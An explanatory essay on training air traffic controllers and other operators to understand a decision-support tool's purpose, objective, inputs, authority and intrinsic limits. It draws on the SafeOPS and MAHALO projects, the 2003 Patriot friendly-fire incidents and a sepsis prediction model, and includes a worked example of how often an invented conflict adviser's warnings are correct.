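# Training Operators of Safety-Critical AI: Teaching a Tool's Philosophy and Limits and Keeping the Training Current

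## Operators, decision-support tools and the case for training

A decision-support tool is a computer system that predicts, warns or recommends while a person makes the decision. Hospitals use such tools to flag patients who may be developing sepsis. Air-defence crews use them to identify radar tracks, and air traffic controllers use them to spot aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. The person can always overrule the tool, but doing so at the right moments requires some knowledge of what the tool is for and where it goes wrong, which the labels on its display do not provide.

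The operator is the person who uses the tool at work, whom aviation texts call the "end user". (The EU's AI Act uses "operator" in a different sense, which covers companies.) The deployer is the organisation that puts the tool into service and employs the operators, such as a hospital or an air navigation service provider, which runs air traffic control in a given airspace. The developer designs the tool, trains its model and issues the updates. Most knowledge of a tool's weaknesses starts with the developer, but the operator needs it during a shift. The deployer usually runs the training that passes it on.

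### Hand-written rules and fitted models

Controllers have long worked with automated warnings, most of which come from rules that engineers wrote by hand. A typical example is the short-term conflict alert, which uses radar positions to project aircraft paths up to two minutes ahead and flashes a label on the screen if two aircraft will come too close. Humm and Abate (2022) reviewed such tools for SafeOPS, a European research project, in *Human Factors Analysis of the Impact of Providing Probabilistic Risk Information*. They call the tools deterministic, meaning that the conflict will happen if nobody reacts and both aircraft carry on as they are. Some versions project every path as a straight line, so they raise a false alarm when an aircraft is about to level off beneath another. But a controller can learn that weakness in one sentence because it follows from a written rule.

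A machine-learning model contains no such rule for anyone to read. Its developers collect past cases and their outcomes, then adjust the model's numerical parameters until its outputs fit those outcomes well. SafeOPS worked on a model that estimates the likelihood of a go-around, in which an arriving aircraft breaks off its landing and climbs away. The model compares the weather and the aircraft's type, speed, descent rate and approach angle with records of earlier approaches at the same airport.

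Humm and Abate see this uncertainty as the main difference from older tools. The output means something different, even though a finished model, like an older tool, can return the same output every time for the same input. A figure of 80% describes how often similar approaches ended in a go-around, and this one may still land. When a situation resembles nothing in the training data, the model still returns a figure in the usual place and colour, and no fault light comes on.

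According to the aviation-safety site SKYbrary, AI differs from ordinary automation in that it learns, changing its behaviour as new data arrives, while ordinary automation is more static. However, a developer can freeze a model before release, so that its behaviour in service changes only when a new version replaces it.

### An invented example: the conflict adviser

The conflict adviser is invented, but each of its parts has a counterpart in research. It is used in en-route control, which handles aircraft between airports. Controllers divide the airspace into sectors, blocks of sky with fixed borders. Two controllers usually share one sector, according to SafeTeam's *Human factors design principles for an en-route digital assistant* (2023), a report from another European project. The executive controller talks to the pilots and keeps the aircraft apart. The planner coordinates with neighbouring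 sectors, looks ahead for trouble and cross-checks the executive's actions.

En-route aircraft are usually considered "apart" if they are separated by at least 5 nautical miles horizontally (about 9 kilometres) or 1,000 feet vertically (about 300 metres). Only one of these is required, so two aircraft may cross at the same point on the map if one flies at least 1,000 feet above the other. A conflict is a predicted situation in which two aircraft will have neither the horizontal nor the vertical separation.

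The adviser's developer fitted it to several years of recorded traffic. It marks pairs of aircraft that will probably conflict within about ten minutes and proposes a solution, such as turning one of them ten degrees to the right. The executive controller may accept, change or ignore the proposal, and gives any instruction to the pilot by radio. The controller's duty still covers every pair in the sector, including pairs the adviser never marks, and continues when the adviser breaks down. The *System-Based Licence Policy Review* (2025) by IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, notes that controllers are ultimately responsible for their decisions in traditional operations, but leaves open who answers for an error by an AI.

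Researchers have already built and tested a tool similar to the invented adviser. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a research project called MAHALO, which built a machine-learning system to detect and resolve conflicts and tested it with 36 controllers in two countries. The developer of Victor5, the digital assistant in the SafeTeam report, was more careful. Victor5 calculates conflicts from a physical model with no AI, so as not to miss any, and the developer considered AI only for picking out flights that will cross a sector without causing problems. Using AI to detect conflicts, as the invented adviser does, risks missing some.

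The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades AI systems by how much they take over from people. *Guidelines on Decision Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Beller, Humm and colleagues, 2022) reproduces EASA's scheme of December 2021. In that scheme, a Level 1A system helps a person gather or analyse information, and a Level 1B system helps with the decision itself. At Level 2 the system decides or acts, and a person oversees it and can override it. EASA has since split Level 2 into cooperation (2A) and collaboration (2B), a distinction set out in IFATCA's *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025). At 2A the system helps operators pursue their own goals. At 2B the person and the system pursue a shared goal, exchange assessments of the situation and rearrange plans and tasks as they go.

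The conflict adviser belongs at 1B, where Beller and colleagues also place the SafeOPS tool. Research has already moved beyond 1B. *Human Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2026) describes CODA, a system that predicts traffic and the controller's workload, fatigue, stress and vigilance, and uses these predictions to propose handing certain tasks or flights to the AI.

### Relying too much and too little

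Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine does not flag. According to Humm and Abate, it can arise when an operator treats a probable answer as certain and shifts the risk of the decision onto the AI. The remedy is calibrated reliance, which means relying on a tool where it is reliable and checking it where it is not.

The designers of the go-around tool, for example, had sensible reasons for letting it miss some go-arounds. Controllers in the SafeOPS workshops disliked false alarms and clutter. They could accept misses as long as the predictions the tool did make carried 90% confidence, according to *Integrating predictive AI into air traffic management workflows*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research information service. Humm and Abate therefore advised showing only highly likely go-arounds, even though the tool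 might then miss many others. The absence of a prediction is thus little evidence that an aircraft will land, and Beller and colleagues warn that a controller must not clear a departure for take-off because the tool hasn't predicted a go-around. Their risk analysis identified a danger that controllers might become too sure an incoming aircraft will land, though they thought this highly unlikely.

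Controllers probably would not learn from experience that an approach without a warning can still end in a go-around. In Europe about 3 approaches in 1,000 do. Suppose the tool catches half of these and nine in ten of its warnings are right. About 1.5 go-arounds per 1,000 approaches would then come without a warning, so the absence of a warning lowers the chance of a go-around from 0.3% to 0.15%. A controller who assumes that every approach without a warning will land will be right, on average, more than 600 times for each time they are wrong. An ordinary week at work would not correct this mistake, so someone has to explain it beforehand.

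Older tools make the mistake more natural. Humm and Abate write that when one of them, the tactical controller tool, shows no warnings, the controller can be assured that no potential conflicts exist at that time. This looks too strong, since they also write in the same review that the tool finds "most" short-term conflicts. Still, a controller who has worked for years with displays on which the absence of warnings was informative will probably read a new display the same way.

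People also err by rejecting good advice. In the MAHALO trials, controllers responded better to advice that matched the separation distance they preferred, and Cocchioni and colleagues report that some users rejected valid solutions because these did not fit their own way of working. Making the advice more transparent had no main effect, but it interacted with how closely the advice matched the controller's style. If controllers accept advice according to how well it fits their habits, their reliance is badly calibrated even when they look suitably sceptical. More reassuringly, CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems* reports that controllers were willing to use the machine-learning system but less keen to accept every solution without inspecting it first. It is unclear whether they would keep inspecting solutions on a busy afternoon after a year of good advice.

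Operators can also misjudge what a tool is for. Thirteen controllers and supervisors tried Victor5 over three weeks, with a brief manual and an invitation to "play" with it. When the SafeTeam researchers asked what they liked least, most said they could not centre the screen on their own sector and pick out the aircraft under their control. They were assessing it as a tool for the executive controller, a use the developer had ruled out for the time being. Nearly all had more than 16 years of experience. The confusion was hardly their fault, since SafeTeam lists executive controllers among the intended users in one place and excludes them in another.

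### What controllers learn about AI today

In spring 2025 IFATCA wrote that air traffic controllers receive no formal training on AI and machine learning, and that the gap is widest for newer methods, such as neural networks, and their limits. The federation contrasted this with radar, for which controllers get a full programme of theory and on-the-job instruction.

IFATCA takes the claim from a 2023 article by Stathis Malakis and Marc Baumgartner, and SKYbrary carries nearly the same sentence. The claim therefore rests on one expert judgement that others have repeated, not on a count of the courses that service providers offer. IFATCA also represents controllers and has an interest in more training for them. The judgement is still plausible, because few controllers have worked with a machine-learning tool in live traffic and providers have had little reason to write a syllabus for one. An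 individual provider may have started writing one since the article appeared.

The federation has been clearer that controllers need training in AI than about what that training should contain. IFATCA's *Review of Automation Policies* (2024) argued that the training controllers usually get before new equipment arrives would probably not be enough for AI. The federation adopted the review's proposed clause that controllers "shall be thoroughly trained and introduced to the new concepts", including machine-learning algorithms, so that they can handle emergencies and system failures. The review also recommended that controllers practise automation failure and fallback procedures at least once a year.

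It is not settled how deep the instruction should go. IFATCA asks whether controllers need to know about topics such as overfitting (when a model matches its training data so closely that it does badly on new cases), data validation and the choice of a model's settings, but gives no answer. It insists that controllers do not want programming lessons, yet its list of future skills includes machine-learning concepts and data analytics. Cocchioni and colleagues lean towards less theory. They suggest that a controller may not need a developer's grasp of neural networks, and that under time pressure it may be enough to know what separation the proposed solution will produce. That seems right for the moment of decision, but it leaves open what a controller should know before the shift begins.

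### Where the recommendation came from

Calls for training in automation are much older than machine learning. IFATCA discussed its first paper on the subject in Copenhagen in 1978 and adopted a policy the following year. The current policy is that formal training, both theoretical and practical, should accompany each stage of a new system's introduction. IFATCA reports that in 1993 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body for aviation, advised in a circular that controllers should retrain before they encounter major changes in live operations.

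The clearest early case for training users of machine-learning tools in air traffic control comes from the SafeOPS project. In May 2022, Humm and Abate called for "proper education of the user" on what to expect of a model's decision process. They argued that people trust a model when its reasoning matches their idea of adequate reasoning, so an operator without such an idea will not trust even a transparent model. That October, the project made this a guideline. EASA had already asked developers to state what training they assume operators have, and Beller and colleagues added that developers should determine what new or modified training the AI requires. They named four subjects: what to expect of the model's decision process, what counts as appropriate advice, what trustworthy behaviour looks like, and what can follow from acting on the outputs.

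Neither passage uses the word "philosophy", and it is unclear who first applied it to this kind of training, but the passages do cover what the tool does, how to use its advice, and the danger of relying on it too much. SafeOPS did not produce a course because it was exploratory research and left training for a later stage. To help controllers with the display, Humm and Abate settled on teaching them the new symbols, although some controllers had said they wanted to know where the percentage came from. Three years later, ICAO's workshop slides *AI Help or loss of skills*, under the premise "System will be wrong", listed an understanding of algorithms and their limits among the new skills for controllers.

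A deployer about to install a tool like the conflict adviser needs much more than a list of subjects. It has to decide exactly what to teach its controllers and when in the tool's development to start designing the training. It then has to keep the training correct as the developer changes the model. After an incident, somebody will also ask how the training affects who is held responsible.

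## A tool's philosophy: what it is built to do and how it is meant to be used

A tool's philosophy is its designers' choices about what it is for and how people should work with it. It has five parts: the tool's purpose, the objective it optimises, the inputs it uses and ignores, the division of authority between tool and operator, and the designers' assumptions about the operator. Displays rarely show any of these, so an operator could use a tool for months without learning about them.

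A tool's purpose is the problem the deployer wanted to solve. IFATCA suggests asking whether the aim was more safety, more capacity or both, and whether anyone documented the reason for introducing the tool. The aim affects controllers' work. If a provider buys a conflict adviser to fit more aircraft into a sector, controllers will have less time to check each proposal than if it buys the same adviser as an extra safety check.

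The objective is the quantity the software makes as large or as small as it can. In the MAHALO trials, for example, one model learned by reinforcement, a method in which a program tries out actions and adjusts itself to reduce a numerical penalty. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, report that they optimised this model to avoid losses of separation and keep detours small, and they called its advice "optimal". But they gave it different options in the project's two trials, and it targeted passing distances of 6.6 to 7.7 nautical miles in Italy and 10.5 to 10.7 in Sweden. The usual minimum is 5. A controller told only that the advice is optimal would not know which distance to expect.

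The tool's inputs matter because a controller knows things that aren't in any data feed. A pilot may have just asked to go around a storm, or the controller of the next sector may have phoned to ask for traffic at a lower level. Advice that doesn't account for these requests can be correct given the tool's inputs and still be useless.

Authority covers who decides and, most importantly, what happens if the operator does nothing. Some systems wait for approval and others act unless someone stops them, but the two can look similar on a screen. The designers' assumptions about the operator are the hardest to find out because often nobody has written them down. A designer may have assumed that the controller scans the whole sector anyway, or checks every proposal for conflicts with a third aircraft.

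A tool's philosophy differs from other things a course might teach. Procedure covers steps such as which key accepts a proposal. General AI literacy covers what machine-learning systems have in common, but not details of a particular tool, such as its target distance. A developer's knowledge includes the model's structure, settings and test results, most of which would not change what a controller does. An explanation concerns a single output. Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) note in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* that EASA separates "operational" explainability, for the people who use a system, from "development" explainability, for designers and auditors. Even a good operational explanation arrives with the advice, when the controller has little time to read it, whereas philosophy can be taught beforehand.

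### How much theory a controller needs

IFATCA rejects programming lessons but wants controllers to be able to understand the algorithms behind a recommendation. This leaves open how much technical detail to teach, including whether to cover topics such as overfitting. *Just Culture and Artificial Intelligence*, by two controllers, Baumgartner and Malakis (2023), had already raised that question. Its list of topics also includes feature engineering (choosing and preparing the model's inputs) and the bias-variance trade-off, which is between a model too simple to capture real patterns and one so flexible that it overfits.

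The best argument for teaching theory is IFATCA's comparison of AI with radar. Baumgartner and Malakis think AI could transform controllers' work as much as radar did in the 1950s. Theory helps when something happens that the syllabus left out. A controller who knows that secondary radar depends on a reply from the aircraft's transponder can make sense of a label that vanishes, even if no instructor mentioned that fault. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with long experience of air defence, similarly argues in *Patriot Wars* that operators often need deep knowledge of an automated system, including how its algorithms determine what it does, to intervene well.

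However, teaching theory takes time, and much of it would not help. Baumgartner and Malakis expect that most controllers would need "ample training and education" just to understand the terms. Of the eight controllers Fennedy and colleagues interviewed, two knew of AI only from the news or friends, and none had written AI code. The comparison with radar also has a weakness. Radar physics is the same in every control centre and lets a controller predict what the screen will show, but a neural network's settings do not let anyone, including its developer, predict what it will propose for two converging aircraft.

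A sensible test for each topic is whether knowing it would change what the controller does with a proposal. The bias-variance trade-off fails this test because the developer settled it before release and the controller can neither see nor change it. Overfitting is worth teaching, but only in terms a controller can use, such as "This adviser learned from our own traffic, and it has seen very few days with the military area active." At least for controllers, this test leads to an answer nearer to IFATCA's position. Instructors need a good deal more theory than their class because they have to put it into these terms.

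### What the MAHALO experiments found

A well-designed tool might need less teaching if its advice resembles what the controller would have done, or if it shows its reasons. MAHALO tested both ideas. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) set out the four combinations as a grid in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*. They call strange advice "stupid AI" when it comes without reasons and "peculiar AI" when it comes with them. Advice that looks right is "confusing" without reasons and "perfect" with them.

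The project's publications give different numbers of participating controllers. Cocchioni and colleagues give 35 in their abstract and 36 in their text. Westin and colleagues count 34 but analysed 32 (18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden) because the data for two were faulty. These figures probably describe different stages. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, and the larger of the two training sets held 1,296 solutions, which matches 36 controllers solving 36 conflicts each. MAHALO's *SIM2B data collection completed* reports 16 controllers in the last Swedish round, which with the 18 in Italy makes 34.

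The controllers first solved conflicts by hand in six short traffic scenes, each repeated six times in disguise. In each scene, two aircraft at the same altitude were heading for the same point. Four to six weeks later, the controllers returned to work with a program that handled the routine work, detected the conflict and proposed a turn. Each controller worked through two of the scenes nine times, once for every combination of three kinds of advice and three amounts of information.

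Personal advice was based on the individual controller's solutions, group advice was based on the group's solutions, and optimised advice was based on neither. The researchers built each personal model from patterns they found in that controller's solutions instead of training it, because each controller had supplied too little data for stable learning. At the lowest level of information, the screen showed a line for the proposed heading. The middle level added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict, and the highest added text giving the targeted passing distance.

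Controllers could accept the recommended turn, adjust it by a few degrees, reverse its direction or change the aircraft's altitude instead. In Sweden they could also reject the advice outright. Controllers then rated how much they agreed with the advice, how closely it resembled their own solution and how well they understood it.

| Trial and scene | Advice that controllers agreed with more | Other findings |
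|---|---|---|
| Italy, scene A | Optimised, over personal and group | Average change to the passing distance: 0.54 miles for optimised advice, 1.62 for personal, 1.52 for group |
| Italy, scene B | No overall difference | More information raised agreement with group advice and lowered it for the other two |
| Sweden, scene A | Personal and optimised, over group | Controllers responded faster to personal than to group advice |
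| Sweden, scene B | Personal and group, over optimised | Controllers often nudged or adjusted the optimised advice |

Advice modelled on each controller's own solutions did well in Sweden and badly in the first Italian scene, where controllers even rated the optimised advice as closer to their own solutions. Westin and colleagues suggest that many controllers had no stable habit to copy. Most varied which aircraft they turned, the direction of the turn and how far apart the two aircraft passed. The optimised advice also differed between the countries. In Italy it came early and involved a small turn, while in Sweden it came late and kept the aircraft more than 10 miles apart.

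The pattern was clearer for passing distance. The researchers split the controllers into halves by how close their usual margin was to the optimised target. In the second Italian scene, with full information on the screen, the median controller in the closer half left the distance unchanged, while the median controller in the other half changed it by 2.57 miles. In the second Swedish scene, the median changes were 1.05 and 3.24 miles. The pattern is suggestive at best, because each group had only seven to nine people and one comparison showed the opposite.

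The extra information had no overall effect. If anything, it made controllers less favourable, probably because they could now see that the target differed from their own. Westin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of transparency is to help a person judge whether a solution suits the situation, which may well lead them to reject it.

Cocchioni and colleagues go further, writing that the greatest benefit came from personalised advice with little transparency, and that transparency is not required as long as the system does the right thing. Their experiments do not fully support these claims. Personalised advice did not consistently produce the best results, and the researchers varied the style of the advice without deliberately including unsafe proposals, so the experiments did not show whether controllers could tell when the system was wrong.

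The ratings of understanding should worry a trainer more. In the first Swedish scene, most controllers rated their understanding of personal advice 5 or 6 out of 6 when the screen showed only a line. They could not have learned the system's reasons from a line. They probably recognised the solution and mistook that for understanding. If so, neither acceptance nor confidence can show that training has worked, because a tool that matches people's habits would score well on both without any training. A better test would be to ask controllers what the tool will propose, and why, in a conflict they would have solved differently.

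The results also suggest that the course should start with the target passing distance and the reason for it, because controllers seem to judge advice largely by that distance. A controller who knows that the adviser targets 7 miles to keep detours short will recognise a tight-looking turn as intended and can decide whether the current traffic needs more room.

### When controllers want an explanation

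Other evidence suggests that controllers have limited use for explanations while handling traffic. Cocchioni and colleagues describe how ARTIMATION, another European project, gave 11 controllers and 10 students conflict solutions with no explanation, with a heat map of alternatives or with a visual story of the solution. According to Fennedy and colleagues, controllers preferred the version with no explanation.

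Fennedy and colleagues therefore asked controllers what they would want an explanation for. They interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries and had them imagine a busy sector in which an AI proposed turning one aircraft and changing another's altitude. They then went through 11 goals an explanation might serve.

All eight controllers wanted an explanation for writing a report afterwards, and seven wanted one for justifying a decision to a supervisor. Six wanted one to learn from the AI, and six wanted one to find out why two similar conflicts had received different advice. When they disagreed with the AI, only half were sure they needed an explanation. When the AI agreed with them, all eight would have accepted the advice and seven needed no explanation. Five also saw no use for an explanation when they doubted the system, and one controller said that distrust would make any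 explanation suspect too.

This was a small study of an imagined tool, and people may behave differently with a real one. Still, the answer about agreement fits the MAHALO ratings and suggests that controllers could miss mistakes they share with the adviser. If both overlook the same third aircraft, they will agree, and the controller will have no reason to ask for an explanation that might have exposed the mistake. Training has to teach controllers to check even when nothing prompts them to.

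Many of the controllers' questions were about the tool in general. Several wanted to know why an AI would deal with one of two equally urgent aircraft first. If the designers built in a rule for that, an instructor can teach it once in a classroom, so the controller doesn't have to ask during a conflict. The controllers' experience supports teaching this in training. All eight said explanations had been very important when they were trainees, and one described instructors pausing the simulator to give them. Two said working out why the AI chose differently could wait until after live operations.

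### Patriot in 2003: trained on the drills

The Patriot air-defence system shows how badly things can go when crews master a tool's procedures but not its philosophy. It used conventional automation, not machine learning, but its crews did much the same job as operators of an AI tool. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

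In Patriot's semi-automatic mode nothing fires until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Commanders would have tolerated a high risk of error in a nuclear war, but Patriot worked lower down, in cluttered air where it was much easier to mistake one object for another.

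When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to handle each step. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, writes that the apparent success left a culture of "trusting the system without question". Over the years, the crew's job had changed from operating the system to supervising it, but the training had not changed to match. Designers had paid little attention to which tasks were left for people, or whether people could do them.

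In its summary report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, listed the system's operating "philosophy" among the shortfalls, along with its protocols, displays and software. All were a poor match for the conditions. The protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but crews engaged only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

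Hawley points out that US units engaged only 11 targets, two of which were friendly, so for a crew about to fire, the error rate was nearly one in five. Two mistakes in 41,000 sorties can still look like excellent reliability, because a crew watching the screen would have seen friendly aircraft pass unharmed day after day.

The Army had reason to expect such mistakes. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but Hawley found that this information never reached operator training. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an Army briefing that year said exercises had already shown that too few aircraft were being positively identified, and it recommended operating Patriot manually.

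Patriot crews got drills instead of this knowledge. Official inquiries criticised the training for "rote drills", and the Army's board of inquiry thought the system too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Patriot units taught air battle operations much as they taught equipment setup. They assessed crews on how well they performed the routines, and crews that did well believed they were ready for combat.

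The loss of the F/A-18 shows the difference between knowing a procedure and knowing who holds the authority to fire. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so units kept their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the system fired once the launchers were ready, and the interceptor hit the F/A-18. The director either did not know what the order would do or had forgotten under pressure. The board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for failing to stop the interceptor in flight, which Hawley thought unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

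Training was one of several causes. The Defense Science Board found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, and that batteries were often cut off from other units' information. It also warned that the data were often too limited to establish exact causes. Hawley had been warning the Army about the automatic mode since 1992, so his account partly vindicates his own advice. But the board also criticised training that taught crews to trust the software, and it finished its inquiry in June 2004, four months before Hawley's team first briefed the Army on the team's findings.

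### The retraining proposed for Patriot crews

Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, proposed replacing the drills with training that would teach crews to make every decision to shoot or hold fire through conscious problem solving, rather than by going along with the system's recommendation. Crews would still first build "routine expertise", meaning competence when everything works as it should, through a proper analysis of the job, clear standards, qualified instructors and feedback after each exercise. They would then build on this to develop "adaptive expertise", the ability to cope when the automation is wrong or the situation fits no drill. The Defense Science Board had made similar recommendations, including confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

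The Army adopted part of this. Hawley reports that by 2017, training included incidents like those of 2003 and taught crews how to query the system to confirm or refute its classifications. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a desktop course in decision-making that Army-sponsored researchers built and tested for launch crews. But most changes were additions to the old curriculum, training had not become substantially longer, and soldiers still moved on before they became truly proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. In 2006, Hawley and colleagues had already named training time, career patterns, training quality and trainees' motivation as the main barriers.

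Hawley himself became less confident that training can solve the problem. He came to question what "adequately trained" means for someone who supervises a nearly autonomous system, since people are poor at watching for rare failures over long periods. A controller with a conflict adviser is in a better position, because the adviser cannot act alone and the controller handles traffic all day. That advantage would shrink if the controller started accepting the adviser's proposals out of habit.

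### A short syllabus for the conflict adviser

A course on the invented conflict adviser's philosophy could be short. The table uses assumed design choices to show how much detail controllers need.

| Part | What controllers learn | What they do in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The adviser draws attention to likely conflicts early and suggests a way out. The provider bought it for safety and has not raised the sector's traffic limit. It does not certify that unmarked pairs are safe. | Explain to a colleague what the adviser is for, and name a job it should not do. |
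| Objective | It targets a passing distance of 7 nautical miles with the shortest detour. It does not count radio calls or the effect on the next sector. | Predict the proposal before it appears, then account for any difference. |
| Inputs | It uses radar positions, speeds, altitudes and flight plans. It has no information on storms, pilots' requests or agreements made by phone. | Handle a proposed turn that would take an aircraft into a storm. |
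| Authority | Nothing reaches the pilot until the controller speaks. Ignoring a proposal leaves both aircraft on their present paths. | Say what will happen if nobody acts, then resolve a conflict that the adviser did not mark. |
| Assumptions about the operator | The designers expected the controller to keep scanning the whole sector and to check each proposal against other traffic. | Work a busy period in which one proposal matches the controller's own plan but brings a third aircraft too close. |

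The instructor should not announce which exercises contain a problem, and should include plenty in which the adviser is right, so that controllers don't learn to reject it automatically. Asking controllers for a prediction before the proposal appears is probably the most useful exercise, because they cannot pass it by recognising a familiar answer. Controllers can learn the keys and menus once they know what a proposal means.

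The provider cannot write the middle column without the developer, who knows what the adviser optimises and which data it receives. Controllers who helped to test the adviser can add what the designers took for granted. The provider also needs the developer's test results, including the poor ones, and someone whose job is to turn them into training. The Army had test results on Patriot's misclassifications before 2003, but its crews did not have them when they went to war.

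## Intrinsic limits: errors that follow from how the tool works

An intrinsic limit is a predictable kind of error that follows from how a tool works and occurs even when nothing is broken. The invented conflict adviser, for example, gets no weather data, so sooner or later it will propose a turn into a storm. Repairs can't prevent this, and although the developer could add a weather feed, that would create a new version with its own limits.

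Other problems can look like intrinsic errors on the screen. In a software fault, the program doesn't do what its designers specified. For instance, it might drop any aircraft with an unusually long callsign. A programmer can correct this kind of fault. In a sensor failure, the tool receives bad data, such as when a radar stops reporting altitudes. Operators also make mistakes, such as when a controller reads the proposed heading off the wrong label.

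Controllers need these distinctions because each kind of error calls for a different response. They should report a fault and stop using the affected function until someone fixes it. If the error comes from an intrinsic limit, they can keep using the tool but should check its output in the conditions where it errs. A controller who reports a limit as a fault will hear that the system works as designed, and may conclude that reporting is pointless.

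The car industry has distinguished intrinsic limits from faults most explicitly. The ISO standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers hazards from "functional insufficiencies", meaning gaps in what the designers specified or components that don't perform well enough. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) gives the example of perception software that fails to identify objects on the road although no hardware has failed. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the standard separates the two because they need different countermeasures, but this creates extra work to keep two sets of safety documents consistent.

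Some problems are both faults and performance limits. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) classes crashed sensor firmware as a fault and the scattering of a sensor's signal by airborne particles as a performance limit, but a cracked lens that lets moisture condense belongs to both categories. ISO's standard also covers misuse that designers could reasonably foresee. By that reasoning, if controllers assume an unmarked pair is safe because their old displays allowed that assumption, the mistake is partly a design problem.

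### Six sources of error

A tool's operational design domain is the range of conditions for which its developer designed and tested it. If a neighbouring country closes its airspace and many flights cross a sector on unfamiliar routes, the conflict adviser will keep producing proposals, but nobody has tested it on such traffic. In hospitals, Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic advises hospitals to disregard version 2's scores in the first hour of a visit if no blood count is available. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that at four US health systems, 10% to 30% of patients with sepsis already met the criteria for it within that hour and without a blood count. The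 model therefore had no usable score for those patients by the time they met the criteria.

Rare cases are a problem even inside the tool's domain. Several years of recorded traffic may contain only a handful of aircraft that lost cabin pressure and dived through the levels below, which leaves the developer little data for training or testing the model. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, studied version 2 of Epic's sepsis model over 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. These included 1,397 obstetric admissions, of which one involved sepsis under the definition used to train the model. For this group, a standard measure of accuracy was good under one definition of sepsis and far worse than chance under another. Each definition identified only one case, so neither result shows how accurate the model is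 for obstetric patients.

Some information never reaches the tool. The conflict adviser, for example, does not receive pilots' requests. Epic's model uses vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' structured assessments, but not doctors' notes, where a doctor may have recorded that the patient seems confused or has a suspected infection.

The tool's objective may also differ from the operator's. The adviser keeps detours short, while a controller may prefer a longer detour that needs one radio call instead of three. In a predictive model, the difference can go unnoticed in the training labels. The model learns to predict whatever its developers counted as a case, which mattered a great deal for the first Epic model.

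Confidence scores mislead when they look like probabilities but aren't. Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model gives scores from 0 to 100, but Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. However high they set the threshold, no more than half of the patients above it had sepsis. Even a score that matches the average frequency of conflicts across a region can be wrong for one sector.

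The last source of error is the threshold above which a tool turns a score into a warning. Unless the scores perfectly separate the cases that need a warning from those that don't, someone has to choose a balance between false alarms, which a low threshold produces, and misses, which a high one produces.

### What a mark from the conflict adviser means

Suppose the adviser examines 10,000 pairs of aircraft, of which 20 are in real conflict. It catches 95% of the real conflicts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 9,980 pairs as conflicts.

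| | Real conflict | No conflict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 19 | about 50 | about 69 |
| Not marked | 1 | about 9,930 | about 9,931 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

Only 19 of the 69 marks are real, or about 28%. The same calculation in general form is:

share of marks that are real = (c × p) / (c × p + f × (1 − p))

Here *p* is the share of pairs in conflict (0.002), *c* is the share of conflicts the tool catches (0.95) and *f* is the share of harmless pairs it wrongly marks (0.005). Harmless pairs are 499 times as common as conflicts, so an error rate of 0.5% among them produces more false marks than true ones.

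With figures of 95% and 0.5%, the adviser classifies 99.5% of pairs correctly, but a tool that never marked anything would classify 99.8% correctly. A provider therefore shouldn't put an overall accuracy figure in its training material.

The share of correct marks also changes with the traffic. The same adviser would be right in about 9% of its marks in a quiet sector with 5 conflicts per 10,000 pairs, and in about 43% with 40 per 10,000. A controller who moves between sectors could easily think the tool had got better or worse when only the traffic had changed.

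Simulator sessions further distort trainees' view of the tool's accuracy because instructors pack them with conflicts. If an exercise contains 20 conflicts among 200 pairs, the adviser will produce 19 true marks and about 1 false one. A trainee would then expect marks to be right 95% of the time in live traffic, where the figure is 28%. Some exercises should therefore include a realistic proportion of conflicts, even though nothing will happen for most of the session. Where that takes too long, the instructor should at least state the live figure and explain why the simulator can't show it.

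A mark raises the chance of a conflict from 1 in 500 to better than 1 in 4. That easily justifies checking the marked aircraft, but not turning one without checking first. Many of the false marks will probably be cases that almost meet the definition of a conflict, such as aircraft that would pass 6 miles apart when the minimum is 5, and a controller may be glad to have noticed those anyway.

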